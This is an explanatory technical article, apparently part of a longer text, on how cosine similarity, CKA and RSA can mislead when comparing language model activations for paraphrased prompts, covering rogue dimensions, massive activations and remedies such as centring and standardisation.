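# Pitfalls of cosine, CKA and RSA similarity when comparing language model activations

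## What it means to compare a language model's activations for two prompts

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, to predict how a text will continue. To study how a model handles meaning, researchers often give it two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words and compute a score for how similar the activations are. Three common scores are cosine similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers then treat a high score as evidence that the model has reached the same internal state from both wordings. The strength of that evidence depends on which activations they compared and what they mean by "the same internal state". The phrase covers several claims, and some can be true while others are false.

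### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If the tokeniser keeps every word whole, "At what temperature does water boil?" has seven tokens and "How hot must water get before it boils?" has nine, not counting the start marker that many models add.

The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention components carry information from earlier tokens into the current one, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector rather than replacing it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this running vector is called the "residual stream" for that reason. Because the additions accumulate, a component early in the stack can influence any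 later one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point by describing the stream as a shared communication channel. The vector for one token after one layer is that token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, has 29 such states per token, counting the starting vector, and each holds 3,072 numbers. The first boiling question therefore produces 203 vectors and the second 261, and the model provides no rule for matching vectors in one set to vectors in the other.

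The similarity between two prompts depends on the token position at which their activations are compared. In decoder-only models, the usual design for text generation, a token's activation depends only on the text up to and including that token, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) sets out. Replacing "boil" with "freeze" in the first question therefore leaves the activations of the first five tokens, including "water", the same at every layer. A researcher who compared the two questions at "water" would find perfect similarity, even though the questions have different answers.

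### One pair at a time, or a whole set at once

The simplest design compares two vectors. Cosine similarity measures the angle between them, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular vectors. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of how models handle different languages, is a typical example. It ran English prompts and their translations through a model and averaged the activations of all tokens in each prompt (mean pooling). At every layer, it then computed the cosine similarity between each English prompt's average and its translation's, and reported the mean over all pairs.

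The other design compares a whole set of prompts with a whole set of paraphrases. Each set has a representation matrix, a table with one row per prompt and one column per dimension. The rows are matched, so row 12 of the first matrix is the twelfth original prompt and row 12 of the second is its paraphrase. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, defines a similarity measure as a function that takes two full matrices and returns a single number. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the rows of one matrix with the pattern among the rows of the other. RSA calculates the dissimilarity between every pair of prompts within each matrix, then correlates the two sets of dissimilarities.

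Both CKA and RSA therefore compare relations among prompts, and neither checks directly whether a prompt lies near its own paraphrase. A two-dimensional example shows that both can give a score of 1 even when no prompt is close to its paraphrase. Suppose three originals have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and their paraphrases have the same activations rotated by 180 degrees, which are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). Each paraphrase points in the opposite direction to its original, so all three cosines are −1, and each paraphrase lies nearer to another prompt's original than to its own. Yet the distances among the originals equal the distances among the paraphrases, so the standard linear form of CKA gives 1, and so does RSA computed on straight-line distances. Adding the vector (100, 100) to every paraphrase would leave both scores at 1.

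This indifference makes sense when two systems share no coordinates. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in psychology, where Shepard and Chipman (1970) compared two sets of relations among the same objects. Items can't be compared directly between two people, or between a brain and a neural network, so only the relations among items can be compared. Two prompts in one model do share coordinates at any given layer, so a set score discards information that a direct comparison would keep. That information could realistically include a constant shift. For example, if every paraphrase opens with "Please tell me", that phrase may shift all the activations in much the same way.

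Cosine can also overstate similarity. If all of a model's activations contain the same large component, every cosine will be high, even between prompts with nothing in common. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports an average cosine between different prompts of about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models it tested and about 0.8 in Pythia. A score of 0.8 for the two boiling questions would therefore be well above average in the Llama and Mistral models but about average in Pythia.

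### The choices that come before the score

Someone has to choose the layer, the token or the method of pooling, the prompts, and the preprocessing before there is anything to score.

A seven-token prompt gives seven vectors at each layer and a nine-token prompt gives nine, so the first step is to choose which token to compare or how to pool them. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) names the two common options, taking the last token or averaging over tokens. The last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt and is used to predict the next token. Some evidence favours averages for capturing meaning. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that the mean over a model's generated tokens matched reference measures of meaning better than any single token did, though that result concerns text the model wrote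 and not the prompt. The choice also interacts with the choice of layer. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared activations for nouns with the models' own word associations. The match peaked in early to middle layers under prompts about meaning, and in later layers when the researchers averaged each word's activations over many natural contexts.

How cosine similarity changes across layers can depend on whether the activations compared come from different prompts or from the same one. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* found that the cosine between different prompts stayed roughly flat across layers. Earlier work had found that cosine rose through the layers of Llama, but it compared tokens within a single prompt, which influence one another as they pass through the layers.

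Whether rewordings lie closer together than unrelated sentences can depend on the preprocessing and the choice of distance. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) uses 1,200 sentences in five languages, built around 40 properties such as *hot*, so that "the object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature" count as two expressions of one property. The paper tests whether sentences about the same property lie closest together, followed by sentences about neighbouring properties and then sentences from different domains. With mean pooling and cosine on raw activations, this order held at no layer of Pythia, Llama or Qwen and at two layers of Gemma. After Godoy Ortiz subtracted the mean and removed the five to eight directions of greatest variance, it held at between 19% and 76% of layers, depending on the model. A third distance rescales each direction by how much activations normally vary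 along it. Under this distance, literal translations were closest together and free rewordings of the same property were farthest apart, even farther than sentences from different domains.

Whether models appear to pull paraphrases together or push them apart also depends on how distance is measured. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put the same questions to models under 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the activations grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They concluded that language models disperse similar inputs, unlike an image classifier, which clusters them. For the image classifier, however, they first scaled every vector to length 1, which limits distances to at most 2, so the two trends are not on the same scale. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* finds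 that raw distances grow with depth even between prompts made of random tokens, mostly because the vectors get longer. It also finds that differences in meaning become visible when centred activations are compared by cosine. The growth that Liu and Chu measured could therefore occur even if paraphrases stayed as close in direction as they were, or moved closer relative to everything else.

### What "paraphrases converge" can mean

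At least seven different claims go under this description. The table states each for the two boiling questions, at some fixed layer and token.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identical vectors | The two activations agree in every number. |
| Closer than unrelated prompts | They lie closer together than either does to "Who painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel?" |
| Closer than equally similar wording | The first question lies closer to its paraphrase than to "How long must water heat before it boils?", which shares just as many words with it. |
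| Same neighbours | In a stock of other prompts, the same ones lie nearest to both. |
| Same decodable meaning | A readout, such as a trained classifier, returns the same value from both activations. |
| Interchangeable | Putting one activation in place of the other leaves the model's answer unchanged. |
| Same output | The model gives both questions the same answer. |

If two prompts produced identical vectors at a given layer and token, that would determine nearly everything else in the table for that layer and token, because no readout or distance could distinguish the vectors. Identical vectors guarantee the same output only at the last layer. After an earlier layer, the remaining layers also use the activations of other tokens, which could still differ.

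*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers are almost surely injective, which means that any two different prompts yield different last-token activations with probability one. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and prompt length, smooth (real-analytic) components, random starting parameters from a continuous distribution, and any finite number of ordinary training steps. Under these assumptions, the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters for which the two activations differ, and then show that gradient descent does not move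 a model onto the set where they are equal.

They also searched 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that shared a last-token activation at any layer of the models they tested. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. One can build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that the guarantee applies to idealised real numbers and a finite set of prompts. Rounding the activations to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, while rounding to 8 bits produced none. Collisions caused by rounding are not evidence that the prompts share a meaning.

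Exact equality of activations is therefore the wrong test of convergence, because paraphrases, unrelated questions, and two versions of one question that differ by a single token all fail it. The injectivity theorem is also not evidence against convergence in any looser sense, since it sets no minimum distance between vectors, and two that are 0.001 apart count as different. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites both the injectivity result and work showing that the residual stream has stable regions, in which small changes to an activation don't change the prediction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to the model's full list of next-token probabilities, so "same output" has to mean the same answer, not the same probabilities.

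The easiest claim to support about distance is that two prompts' activations are closer to each other than to those of unrelated prompts. This does not imply that they are closer than the activations of prompts with equally similar wording. Two questions about boiling water share a topic and some words, and either could make their activations similar. The reverse implication normally holds, because unrelated prompts tend to be farther apart than prompts that share words. A claim that activations converge is much stronger when the comparison includes a contrast of this kind. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a block-stacking puzzle with renamed actions. Using centred activations, it reports that the model came to encode equivalent actions similarly across the different namings, while the similarity between different actions became increasingly negative. A general drift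 towards higher similarity could not produce this pattern.

In the half-turn example, every prompt keeps its neighbours within its own set but ends up far from its paraphrase, so shared neighbours do not show that two activations are close. Shared neighbours may also reflect something other than the content of the question. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) sorted models' activations on mathematics problems into clusters. A paraphrase stayed in its original's cluster in 70% to 84% of cases for seven of eight models, and in 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. But asking for a different method of solution moved the activation to another cluster in 60% to 96% of cases, which suggests that the clusters reflect how the model approaches a problem more than which problem it is.

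None of these claims establishes that two activations are interchangeable, but authors sometimes infer this from a similarity score alone. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) compared causal reasoning questions in English, in Chinese and with altered word order, and kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly in both forms. Cosine similarity was relatively high in the final layers for all forms, from which the paper infers "functionally equivalent" representations. But final-layer activations are about to be turned into predictions, and both predictions in each pair were correct, so some similarity there would arise even if the earlier computations were very different. Activation patching tests interchangeability directly by putting an activation from one run into another and measuring the change in output. Interchangeable activations may also be far apart, because they can differ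 in directions that don't affect the later layers.

A model's outputs are a weak guide to what happened inside it, and *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) notes that findings on models' sensitivity to paraphrase still mostly concern outputs. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) shows that two prompts can match in the count decoded from the model's activations but differ in the model's answer, or the reverse. The study gave Llama 3.2 3B a counting task in five wordings and decoded the number present in the residual stream just before a late layer that can overwrite the count. The decoded number was 10, the correct count, for both the original wording and one beginning "how many", but the model answered 14 to the first and 10 to the second. It also answered 10 to a third wording, which asked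 for a tally, although the decoded number was 8.

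## Cosine similarity and the few dimensions that dominate it

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each dimension of the activation. In many language models, a handful of terms out of hundreds or thousands make up most of the sum, so a high score may mean only that two activations agree in those few dimensions.

### The formula and its terms

For two activations u and v with d dimensions each, the cosine is

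cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by the lengths leaves only direction, so doubling every entry of u does not change the score. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the score into one contribution per dimension. Dimension i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and the contributions add up to the cosine. A dimension where both activations have the value 10 adds a hundred times as much as one where both have the value 1.

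The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) share only their first coordinate, yet their cosine is 100/101, or 0.990, all of it from that coordinate. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0.2) are nearly identical and score 0.9998. Without the first coordinate, the first pair would score 0 and the second 0.98, so one large shared value reduces the gap between the pairs from 0.98 to 0.01.

Ethayarajh (2019) measured this effect by the anisotropy of a layer, defined as the expected cosine similarity between the activations of two randomly chosen words in a corpus. Researchers estimate it by averaging over a sample of pairs. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be close to 0. If the average is 0.9, a score of 0.9 for two paraphrases is no higher than chance. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so anisotropy can also be split into each dimension's average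 contribution.

Timkey and van Schijndel used that split on GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 dimensions and 12 layers. They took activations for 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and drew 500,000 random pairs. If every dimension contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13% of the average cosine. In the eleventh layer of XLNet, one dimension supplied 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three dimensions together supplied 97%. Timkey and van Schijndel called these "rogue dimensions". In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, no dimension supplied more than about 11%.

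### Constant offsets and high-variance dimensions

A dimension can contribute the most to the average cosine without determining which pairs score higher than others. For example, if a dimension has the same large value for every token, it pushes nearly all cosines towards 1, but the differences between scores come from the other dimensions. The scores are then misleading as absolute numbers, though their order may still be informative.

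Even a constant offset can somewhat change the order in which cosine ranks pairs. When the offset c is large, the cosine is approximately 1 minus D²/(2c²), where D is the straight-line distance between the remaining parts of the two vectors, so the score ranks pairs by that distance instead of by the angle between those parts. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 3, 0) score 0.982, lower than the 0.990 for the unrelated pair, although their remaining parts point in the same direction.

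A high-variance dimension can distort cosine similarity even when its mean is zero. In the four activations (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1), (−10, 1, 0) and (−10, 0, 1), the first coordinate averages zero, so it doesn't raise the average cosine. If the other two coordinates carry the meaning, the first and third activations should match, but their cosine is −0.98. The cosine of the first and second, which differ in meaning, is 0.99. Subtracting the mean from each dimension doesn't help, because the first coordinate still ranges from −10 to 10. Then dividing each dimension by its standard deviation changes the cosine to 0.33 for the matching pair and −0.33 for the other.

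To test whether the dimensions that contributed most to the cosine also determined which pairs scored high, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top one, three or five and recomputed the cosine for the same 500,000 pairs. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in the original scores that the new scores explain. An r² near 1 means the deleted dimensions had little influence on which pairs scored high, and the closer it is to 0, the more influence they had.

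| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

In all four models, the dominant dimensions of the late layers also determined most of the ranking. BERT shows most clearly that the average cosine can mislead on its own. Its average was a moderate 0.51, but a single dimension accounted for nearly all the differences between pairs. The problem was much smaller for the vectors that enter the first layer, where r² stayed above 0.99 in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet even after five dimensions were deleted.

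A dominant dimension can also be mostly an offset, which inflates almost every cosine score but changes relatively few rankings. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) applied mean pooling to whole sentences, as many paraphrase studies do. In the eighth layer of XLM-R, a multilingual model, random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.92, and one dimension contributed 0.77 of that. Setting this dimension to zero improved the model's accuracy at finding a sentence's translation only from 50.4% to 53.0%, while zeroing 18 large dimensions raised it to 60.1%.

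In a paraphrase study, a constant offset or a high-variance dimension can distort the mean cosine of paraphrase pairs. A retrieval test, which checks whether each prompt's nearest neighbour is its own paraphrase, is largely protected from the offset but not from the high-variance dimension.

### Massive activations in newer models

Two 2026 studies of the Llama and Qwen families, which are closer to the models researchers now use, describe massive activations. These are values several orders of magnitude above the typical scale. They occur in a few fixed dimensions and at only a few tokens, whereas a rogue dimension can affect every token.

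*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through the network, counting each layer as two blocks, one for attention and one for the feed-forward network. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream. Later blocks add amounts typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same dimensions, so the values persist through most of the network. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the 14th block writes the values and the 70th and 72nd cancel them.

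The feed-forward network is the main source of the spikes. In these models it multiplies two linear projections of the same input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's component along one direction. Sun and colleagues found that the affected dimensions share nearly the same direction. When a token's activation lines up with it, those dimensions spike together in almost fixed proportions. The spikes are rare because few tokens have activations that line up with this direction.

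In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-4B, where the spike occurs at the first token. After the spike appears, the first token's activation keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. Qwen3-4B adds no start marker to the prompt, so the first token is ordinary text and a fixed marker cannot explain the similarity. In those layers, the activations at "At" and "How" in the two boiling questions should therefore be almost identical to each other and to the activation at the first word of a question about the Sistine Chapel.

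Mean pooling includes the first token by default, though few researchers would choose to compare prompts at that token alone. Suppose one dimension has the value 1,000 at the first token, and the other 3,072 entries of the pooled activation have a magnitude of about 1. Averaging over seven tokens leaves 143 in the large dimension, and averaging over nine leaves 111. The pooled activations of a seven-token and a nine-token prompt would then have a cosine of about 0.83, even if they had nothing else in common. This cosine would fall as the prompts got longer.

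Which layers contain the spikes could also produce a misleading pattern across the network. Pooled cosine might jump in an early layer, stay high through the middle layers and drop near the end, even if the model processed the meaning of the prompts the same way throughout. A researcher could mistake the plateau for a stage at which different wordings share one representation. Leaving the first token out of the average is an easy check, but it will not help if other tokens in the prompt also have spikes.

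### How far the average cosine varies

Comparing prompts at their last tokens avoids most massive activations, since few tokens have them. This may partly explain why *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, which compared last tokens, found a low average cosine similarity of 0.2 for Llama and Mistral. A low average at the last token therefore doesn't guarantee a low average after mean pooling, even in the same model.

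The average cosine can differ between languages as well as between models. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* tested a version of XLM-R that had extra training for comparing sentences. Random pairs of sentences had an average cosine of 0.17 in English and 0.59 in Swahili. A cosine of 0.6 between paraphrases would therefore be far above the random average in English but about equal to it in Swahili.

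Punctuation can also affect the last token. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions in all four of their models reacted strongly to full stops, the first position in the text, or both. A paraphrase that turns a question into a request may change the final token from a question mark to a full stop, and that change alone could lower the cosine.

Cosine can also understate similarity, though this error gets less attention than inflated scores. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings with human judgements of word similarity. Cosine understated the similarity of frequent words, both to other words and to the same word in another context, even after they controlled for words with several meanings. They traced the effect to how often words occur in the training data.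 A low cosine between two paraphrases may therefore partly reflect how common their words are.

### What each remedy discards

Four remedies are common. Three transform the activations before anyone computes a cosine, and rank correlation replaces the cosine itself.

| Remedy | What it does | What it discards | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts each dimension's mean over a reference set of prompts | Whatever the reference prompts have in common | High-variance dimensions stay dominant |
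| Standardisation | Centres, then divides each dimension by its standard deviation | Differences in spread between dimensions | Dimensions that barely vary count as much as any other |
| Removing top components | Centres, then deletes the directions along which activations vary most | Everything along those directions, including any signal | The result depends on how many directions the researcher deletes |
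| Rank correlation | Replaces each entry with its rank within the activation, then correlates the ranks | The size of the differences between entries | A pattern of high and low dimensions common to all prompts still raises the score |

Centring works well when the activations share a constant offset. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found that centred cosine reveals differences in topic and meaning, which supports using it with current models. But the result depends on the reference set used to compute the mean. If a researcher centres two different activations on their own mean, they become exact opposites and their cosine is always −1. If every reference prompt is about boiling water, centring removes what the prompts have in common and leaves mainly differences in wording. The mean should come from a large, varied set of prompts rather than from the pairs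 being tested.

Pearson correlation between two activations centres each one by subtracting the average of its own entries. It does not subtract each dimension's average across prompts, so it leaves a rogue dimension in place. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found that Pearson correlation and cosine ranked pairs almost identically in all 19 models tested.

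Standardisation suits a dominant dimension that also has high variance. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the four remedies on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardisation was the most reliable and improved the match with human ratings everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions had very high variance. Rank correlation helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardisation or removing the top components.

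After standardisation, the late layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, and sometimes better. Raw cosine had wrongly suggested that late layers lose information about word meaning, because the rogue dimensions obscured that information.

Standardisation rescales each dimension separately, so it may leave much of a dominant direction intact when that direction combines many dimensions. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* points out that such a direction can make activations highly anisotropic even when no single dimension is an outlier. Removing top components can delete it.

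Parupudi's study gives the best evidence on when removal helps. It covers 19 parameter-free metrics, 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. The models include GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, as well as models trained to compare sentences. Parupudi divided the models by whether their most variable dimension held more or less than 1% of the total variance. On average, the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with the labels by 0.001 in the ten models below 1% and by 0.055 in the nine above it, where rank correlation alone improved it by 0.053.

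For those nine models, removing the dominant directions helped more than changing the metric. Cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.364 after Parupudi removed the top direction and to 0.417 after he removed the top ten. Removing the top ten also erased 87% of the alternative metrics' 0.055 advantage over cosine, while removing ten random directions as a control only reduced it to 0.049. In the ten models whose variance was well spread, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, which suggests that those directions carried useful information.

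The variance share also predicted the gain from switching metrics better than the average cosine did, with a linear correlation of 0.95 against 0.69. Part of this difference is due to GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one dimension. The rest is plausibly because the average cosine mixes constant offsets with high variance, and only high variance seriously disturbs the ranking. Researchers who plan to rank pairs should therefore check both the variance share and the average cosine on their own activations.

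One drawback of removing components is that no rule determines how many to remove. Godoy Ortiz removed from one to ten and recorded the layers at which mean-pooled sentences fell into the expected order of relatedness. With one to three components removed, no layer in any of the four models showed that order. With four removed, some layers in every model did. Removing more increased the number of such layers in Llama and Qwen, but in Gemma it fell from 12 to 6 before rising to 17, and in Pythia it returned to zero at five and six components. Conclusions about Pythia drawn from a single setting could therefore differ widely depending on the number removed.

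A separate retrieval test makes it less likely that the order is an artefact of this choice. Godoy Ortiz checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbour among 40 candidates in another language expressed the same property. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. At the middle layer, removing the top directions raised accuracy from 22.5% to 60.8% in Llama and from 34.6% to 72.6% in Qwen, but only from 22.0% to 33.0% in Gemma.

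### Whether outlier dimensions do useful work

Deleting a dimension makes sense only if it is irrelevant to the question, and critics of these remedies argue that models depend on their outlier dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by zeroing each dimension in turn and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine made almost no difference to the predictions. This mismatch between influence on cosine and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Across the models, zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its share of the cosine.

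That experiment covered only the last four layers of each model. Sun and colleagues found that late blocks in Llama and Qwen cancel massive activations before the model produces its output, so a test near the end would miss any role they play earlier. In their account, massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Before each attention block, the model rescales every activation vector to a standard length. This turns a token with massive values into a nearly constant vector with a few large entries, which the model can use like a fixed parameter.

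Shi and colleagues also conclude that attention sinks have a function. When they weakened the massive activation in Qwen3-4B by masking some of the dimensions that feed into attention, the model's scores on several benchmarks rose slightly, for instance from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They recommend making sinks less dominant without removing them. Sun and colleagues report that changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without harming language modelling. These findings are compatible if a model can learn to do without outliers but comes to depend on them when its design encourages them. Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) found something similar in BERT. Zeroing outlier weights after fine-tuning significantly reduced performance, but a model whose outlier weights were zeroed before fine-tuning recovered most of the lost performance.

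A dimension can be essential to the model but useless for comparing prompts. If the first token's activation is nearly the same for every input, it holds almost no information about the prompt, so removing its contribution to a similarity score loses almost nothing. The objection is stronger against deleting high-variance directions, because these do distinguish prompts. In Godoy Ortiz's multilingual sentences, the dominant directions mostly encoded the sentence's language. A researcher testing whether translations share a meaning has good reason to remove these directions, but they must be kept to support a claim that the two activations are interchangeable, because the model needs language information to answer in the right language.

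### Whether training determines the angles at all

All four remedies assume that the angles between activations are meaningful once the outliers are under control. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) challenge that assumption for a simpler kind of model, matrix factorisation, which many recommendation systems use. It learns a vector, called an embedding, for each user and each item. It then predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings, which is cosine similarity without the division by the vectors' lengths.

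Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that their cosine is 0, and a user has the embedding (2, 3). The predictions are 5 and −1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, the items become (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the user becomes (0.2, 3). The predictions do not change, but the cosine between the items is now 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead would make it −0.98. Since the predictions are the same in all three cases, they cannot be used to choose between the cosines.

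Whether training determines the cosines depends on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers in the model. When Steck and colleagues penalise the product of the user and item matrices, every such rescaling is equally good, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one special case, a permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. When they penalise each matrix separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosine. They leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of meaning.

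Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective is at fault. If training forces every item's embedding to have length 1, stretching a coordinate would usually break the constraint, so coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely. He overlooks some special cases in his proof. The two items above, scaled to length 1, can still move to a cosine of 0.5 without changing length or any prediction, if the user embeddings change to compensate. With many varied items, though, the constraint normally works as he claims. He concedes that normalising vectors after training does not solve the problem and that deep networks remain vulnerable to it. Both concessions apply to a language model's hidden states, since next-token training does not constrain them to be comparable by cosine.

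Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models, though they expect deep models to have similar or worse problems. The exact argument does not carry over to the residual stream of models such as Llama, where each block first divides the activation by its length. Stretching one coordinate would change that length by a different amount for each token, so the next block's weights could not fully undo it. The argument does apply inside a plain attention head, which uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Enlarging the keys in one dimension and shrinking the queries to match would change the cosine between two keys without changing any output. Cosine similarity is therefore harder to justify for keys than for residual-stream activations.

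A weaker version of the warning applies to hidden states. Once a model is trained, the cosine between two prompts' activations is fixed, but it weights each dimension by the size of its values, while the model's later layers can amplify a small dimension or nearly ignore a large one. In XLNet, the extreme example, one dimension supplied almost all of the average cosine in the late layers but had a negligible effect on the predictions.

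*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) examines whether nearby sentence embeddings hold similar information, using FlashHolmes, a benchmark of tasks that range from word forms and syntax to discourse and reasoning. Embeddings that were close together did not reliably perform similarly on these tasks. The paper concludes that cosine is too shallow to reveal the linguistic features that sentences share. It did not test paraphrases at a fixed layer of a decoder-only model, so cosine may work better there, but that has to be shown for the activations in question.

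## Centred kernel alignment, outliers and dominant directions

Linear CKA is also a cosine, taken between two tables of similarities treated as vectors. One table holds the similarities among the original prompts, and the other holds those among their paraphrases. A few large terms can dominate CKA, as they can dominate cosine similarity between activations, but in CKA those terms can come from a single unusual prompt as well as from a single large dimension.

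### From two sets of activations to one number

Let X hold the activations of n prompts, one prompt per row, and let Y hold the activations of their paraphrases in the same order. Linear CKA takes three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in X and Y separately.
2. Compute the dot product of every pair of rows within each matrix. This gives two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, known as Gram matrices.
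3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the sizes of the tables.

In symbols,

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Papers often write the numerator as HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is the same sum up to a constant that cancels. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables and counts it among the most widely used measures. The numerator also equals the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, which holds the dot product of every column of Y with every column of X.

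Rotating all the activations in either set together, multiplying them all by the same number, or adding the same vector to each leaves the CKA score unchanged. Stretching a single dimension changes it.

Kornblith et al. (2019) chose these properties in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to compare networks trained from different random initialisations. Such networks may learn the same features but store them in different neurons. Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation, so a score that ignores rotation also ignores their order.

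Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to change when single dimensions are stretched. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores such stretching and every other invertible linear transformation. They prove that any measure with this property gives the same result for all activations that have at least as many dimensions as examples, provided the rows are linearly independent. With 500 prompts and the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B, CCA could not distinguish good paraphrases from random sentences. They also argue that the relative amount of variation along each direction is informative, because networks with different starting points develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

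"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" (Kornblith et al., 2019) tested CKA on ten image classifiers with the same architecture by finding each layer's most similar layer in the other networks. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for CCA and its variants. CKA had less of an advantage in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, because all the measures did reasonably well there.

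CKA's success at matching layers across networks does not show that it can distinguish paraphrases from other prompts. Comparing two wordings in one model, in which the dimensions already correspond, is a different task.

### How one prompt can decide the score

When each activation is a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. The table gives four small cases.

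| Original prompts | Paraphrases | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1, 20 | −1, −1, 1, 1, 20 | 0.975 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, −1, 1, 20 | 0.012 |

In the top row, the original activations separate prompts 1 and 3 from prompts 2 and 4, while the paraphrases separate 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. Half the products of matching table entries are positive and half are negative, so they cancel.

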